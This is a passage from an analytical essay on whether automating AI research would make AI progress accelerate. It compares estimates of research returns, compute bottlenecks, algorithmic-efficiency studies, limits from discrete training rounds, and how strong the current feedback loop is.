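By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The starting point is fairly cautious because it includes no immediate speedup from full automation, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume a factor of 8.

But a β of 1.01 means that φ is −0.01, so past ideas give no net help and all of the acceleration comes from a λ above one. At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6. Jones's argument that researchers duplicate each other's work implies that output should rise by a factor of less than two, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above one unrealistic. With φ at −0.01 and λ at one, progress would not accelerate.

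This doesn't refute the case, since r can be about right even if λ and β are not, and Ho and Whitfill hope this is true of their estimates. If r is 1.39, as these averages imply, a λ of 0.8 would mean a φ of about 0.42. Progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 28 months to become ten times as fast, or about 55 months if λ were 0.4. Seventeen months is probably too short for the r that Chan and colleagues use, unless there is reason to think that AI researchers make each other more productive.

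The three sets of values differ far more in φ and in pace than in r:

| Source | λ | φ | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GATE | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Davidson and Houlden, labour only | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 97% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | −0.01 | 1.39 | 76% |

All of these calculations assume that AI does all AI software research, which is not yet true. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

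### Software and hardware together

If AI also improves hardware, growth may accelerate even when r for software research is not above one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and better chips each help improve the other. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

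A much simpler model than theirs shows how the technological loop can pass the threshold. The AI workforce doubles whenever either compute or software efficiency doubles. If AI does all software research and some share s of hardware research, then doubling the workforce eventually yields r doublings of software efficiency and s times r_H doublings of hardware performance, where r_H is the returns to hardware research. Progress accelerates if

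r + s·r_H > 1

If r is 0.8 for software, as in computer chess, and r_H is 5, as in Davidson's estimate for graphics chips, software research alone falls short of the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. But automating 5 percent of hardware research adds 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, where the equations reach infinity, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this in their model, as long as automation advances fast enough.

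Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The two chip loops, which have the better odds, are slower because a better chip design can't add to the AI workforce until a factory has made the chips.

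## The case that compute limits or a faulty model undo the result

AI companies have improved their software by adding both researchers and compute. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so some past progress came from having more chips. In a software-only loop, the AI workforce grows but the stock of chips doesn't. Estimates of r from years when both grew therefore overstate what extra researchers can achieve without more chips.

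### What remains of r when compute is fixed

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r from OpenAI data, about 0.96, gives compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third. They derived these weights from OpenAI's spending, assuming that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which puts compute's share at 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill averaged the two shares.

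If research effort is a weighted product of the two inputs, Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ (E^w L^(1−w))^λ A^φ

where E is the compute for experiments and w is its weight. Now hold E fixed and let AI do the research, so that L = C·A. The exponent on A is (1 − w)λ + φ, and progress accelerates only if (1 − w)r is above one.

With w at two-thirds, only a third of r counts. The OpenAI estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and the central estimates from publication counts fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Only the very top of the 90 percent interval for language models, originally 3.21, stays above one. The threshold that φ has to exceed also rises, from 0.2 to 0.73 at λ = 0.8.

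Davidson and Houlden already allow for fixed compute, but they give it a weight of one-half. If that weight rises to two-thirds while λ and β stay the same, r falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues does not account for fixed compute.

### Whether labour can replace compute

A weighted product is only one way to combine people and compute. Extra researchers might make up for missing compute by designing better experiments, or they might sit idle while they wait for chips. The relevant quantity is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case requires:

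| Elasticity of substitution | Progress accelerates if | Effect of adding researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | They can make up for missing compute |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − w)λ > 1 | They help, but less |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Research effort hits a ceiling |

In the last row, the fixed stock of compute limits research, so the model eventually behaves like one with a fixed research staff. Whitfill and Wu consider φ above one fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

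Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, the estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. But the companies were also training ever larger models, and a useful experiment may need to be nearly as large as the best model of its day. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

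Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls from above one to 0.89 when compute is priced differently.

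Davidson has replied that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If AI systems need half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow with A, and the condition is again φ + λ > 1, even if labour can't replace compute at all.

This reply works only if the same improvements make both training and running models more efficient. Most experiments involve training models, while AI researchers use compute to run them, and the two kinds of efficiency may not rise together. The reply also fails if experiments have to be as large as frontier models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve frontier models and experiments in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run stays the same. A company could avoid this limit if it stopped pushing the frontier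 forward, at least for a while.

Even if the reply is only partly right, some of the estimates can still pass the threshold. Suppose that each doubling of A lets the same chips run 2^x times as many experiments, where x is a number nobody has measured. With w at two-thirds, the share of r that counts is 1/3 + 2x/3. The language-model estimate of 1.9 then reaches the threshold when x is about 0.3, and an estimate of 1.2 reaches it when x is 0.75. The OpenAI estimate of 0.96 falls short even if x is 1.

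### Software gains that depend on compute

Compute may also have inflated the measured progress in software. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations made training small models only about 8 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, brings the total to less than 100 times.

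Most of the missing gains seem to appear only at large scale. The biggest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which current language models use. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues raised the level of performance that both designs had to reach. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the switch accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could explain.

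When gains depend on scale, measured efficiency can rise even if nobody has a new idea. Suppose a company trains the same modern type of transformer every year and only adds compute. Its efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against a slightly simpler transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so there is no growth. Anyone who fitted Jones's equation to the LSTM comparison would credit researchers with steady progress, even though the growth would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

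A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 0.74 a year in natural logarithms. If research effort grew by 1.15 a year, as in the OpenAI estimate, r would be 0.64 instead of 0.96, before any correction for fixed compute. The gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, which would put r below 0.37. These figures are rough because the effort data begin only in late 2022.

But Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating far beyond their experiments. They also covered innovations only through 2023, which leaves out reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists higher estimates that cover more than the initial training run, including one of tenfold a year. That estimate would raise r to 2.0, or 0.67 with compute fixed and a weight of two-thirds.

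Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the past pattern might not continue. Companies that expected more compute every year had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could instead look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### What A should measure

Most estimates of r use training efficiency for A, mainly because that is what the available data measure. But the size of the AI workforce depends on running efficiency, and what the workforce can do depends on capability. Training efficiency, running efficiency and capability can grow at different rates.

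*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without enlarging the AI workforce. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the lower of the returns to capability and efficiency, which must be above one.

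The paper estimates efficiency growth by combining three estimates based on training with the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. The pooled growth rate is 0.92 a year. Dividing it by the growth rate of laboratory staff, 0.86, gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The paper estimates capability returns from the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems complete with a 50 percent success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling is estimated to automate about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Capability returns are 3.45 after subtracting the part due to more training compute, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

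Both returns exceed one in 49 percent of the paper's simulations, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent. The 49 percent reflects the spread of the published inputs and is not an estimate of the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments. If research effort grew by 1.15 a year, as it does when OpenAI's compute is included, efficiency returns would fall to 0.8. But the model may understate what very capable AI could do. In the model, an AI that chooses experiments better than any human is only more efficient at that one task, although better choices could reduce the need for compute throughout the research process.

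Ord points out that some measures of A could even become infinite without much happening. If A were the average time between an AI system's mistakes on a certain kind of task, it would become infinite as soon as the system stopped making those mistakes, even if the system were still worse than people at everything else.

### Limits on how fast research can go

Jones's equation puts no hard limit on how much parallel research can speed up progress. At λ = 0.8, a million times as many researchers would make progress 63,000 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress would take about eight minutes. Few useful experiments would finish in that time. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve at once, so a sudden jump in the number of researchers can't produce an arbitrarily large jump in A. Ho and Whitfill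 think this solves the problem but note that the new equation is harder to estimate.

Ord considers a different limit, supposing that AI always needs at least some minimum time to produce an improved successor. AI can then produce only finitely many successors before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite by that date, no matter how high the returns are.

Growth in discrete rounds can still outgrow any exponential. Suppose A starts at 2 and increases by A² each round. After successive rounds it is 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity halfway through the first round.

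A would become infinite only if the rounds shrank towards zero quickly enough, for example by halving in length each time. Ord considers this highly unlikely. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. But companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. If rounds stop getting shorter and each one raises A by the same proportion, A grows exponentially and fast until it approaches some limit of its own.

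This makes r less useful for predicting how long an acceleration would last, though it doesn't undermine forecasts of a large but finite speedup, such as the tenfold one that Chan and colleagues calculate. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

The estimates of r mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. In their model, this requires that

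r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained per unit of software progress) > 1

They put r at about one, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of training compute, and they assume better software has the same effect. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

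Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models to see how far AI companies are from this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not found a clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point.

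Even this figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and they cite another survey, of technical workers, that found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Those gains would amount to only 2 to 4 percent a point. Research also needs compute, so research effort rises less than proportionally with engineers' productivity. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research effort by 59 percent, or about 3 percent a point.

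But the 9 percent is an average, and recent points have probably added more than early ones. A fourfold gain over just the last nine of the 16 points would have reached the threshold. The threshold also falls as r rises. It would be 24 percent at an r of 0.64 but about 8 percent at an r of 2.0, which the 9 percent average already exceeds. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

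The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. All its authors now share this view. Previously, even the one with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

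A speedup of this kind is relevant to when AI could take over research, but it doesn't measure r. If AI multiplies a company's research effort by m, progress in Jones's equation becomes m^λ times as fast, whatever the value of φ. Two companies could both be moving twice as fast today, one with an r of 1.6 and the other with an r of 0.67, but only the first could keep accelerating on software alone.

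Telling them apart would require data on how the speedup changes as software improves while compute stays fixed, but compute has not stayed fixed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the current speedup may therefore come from running far more AI, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep doing.
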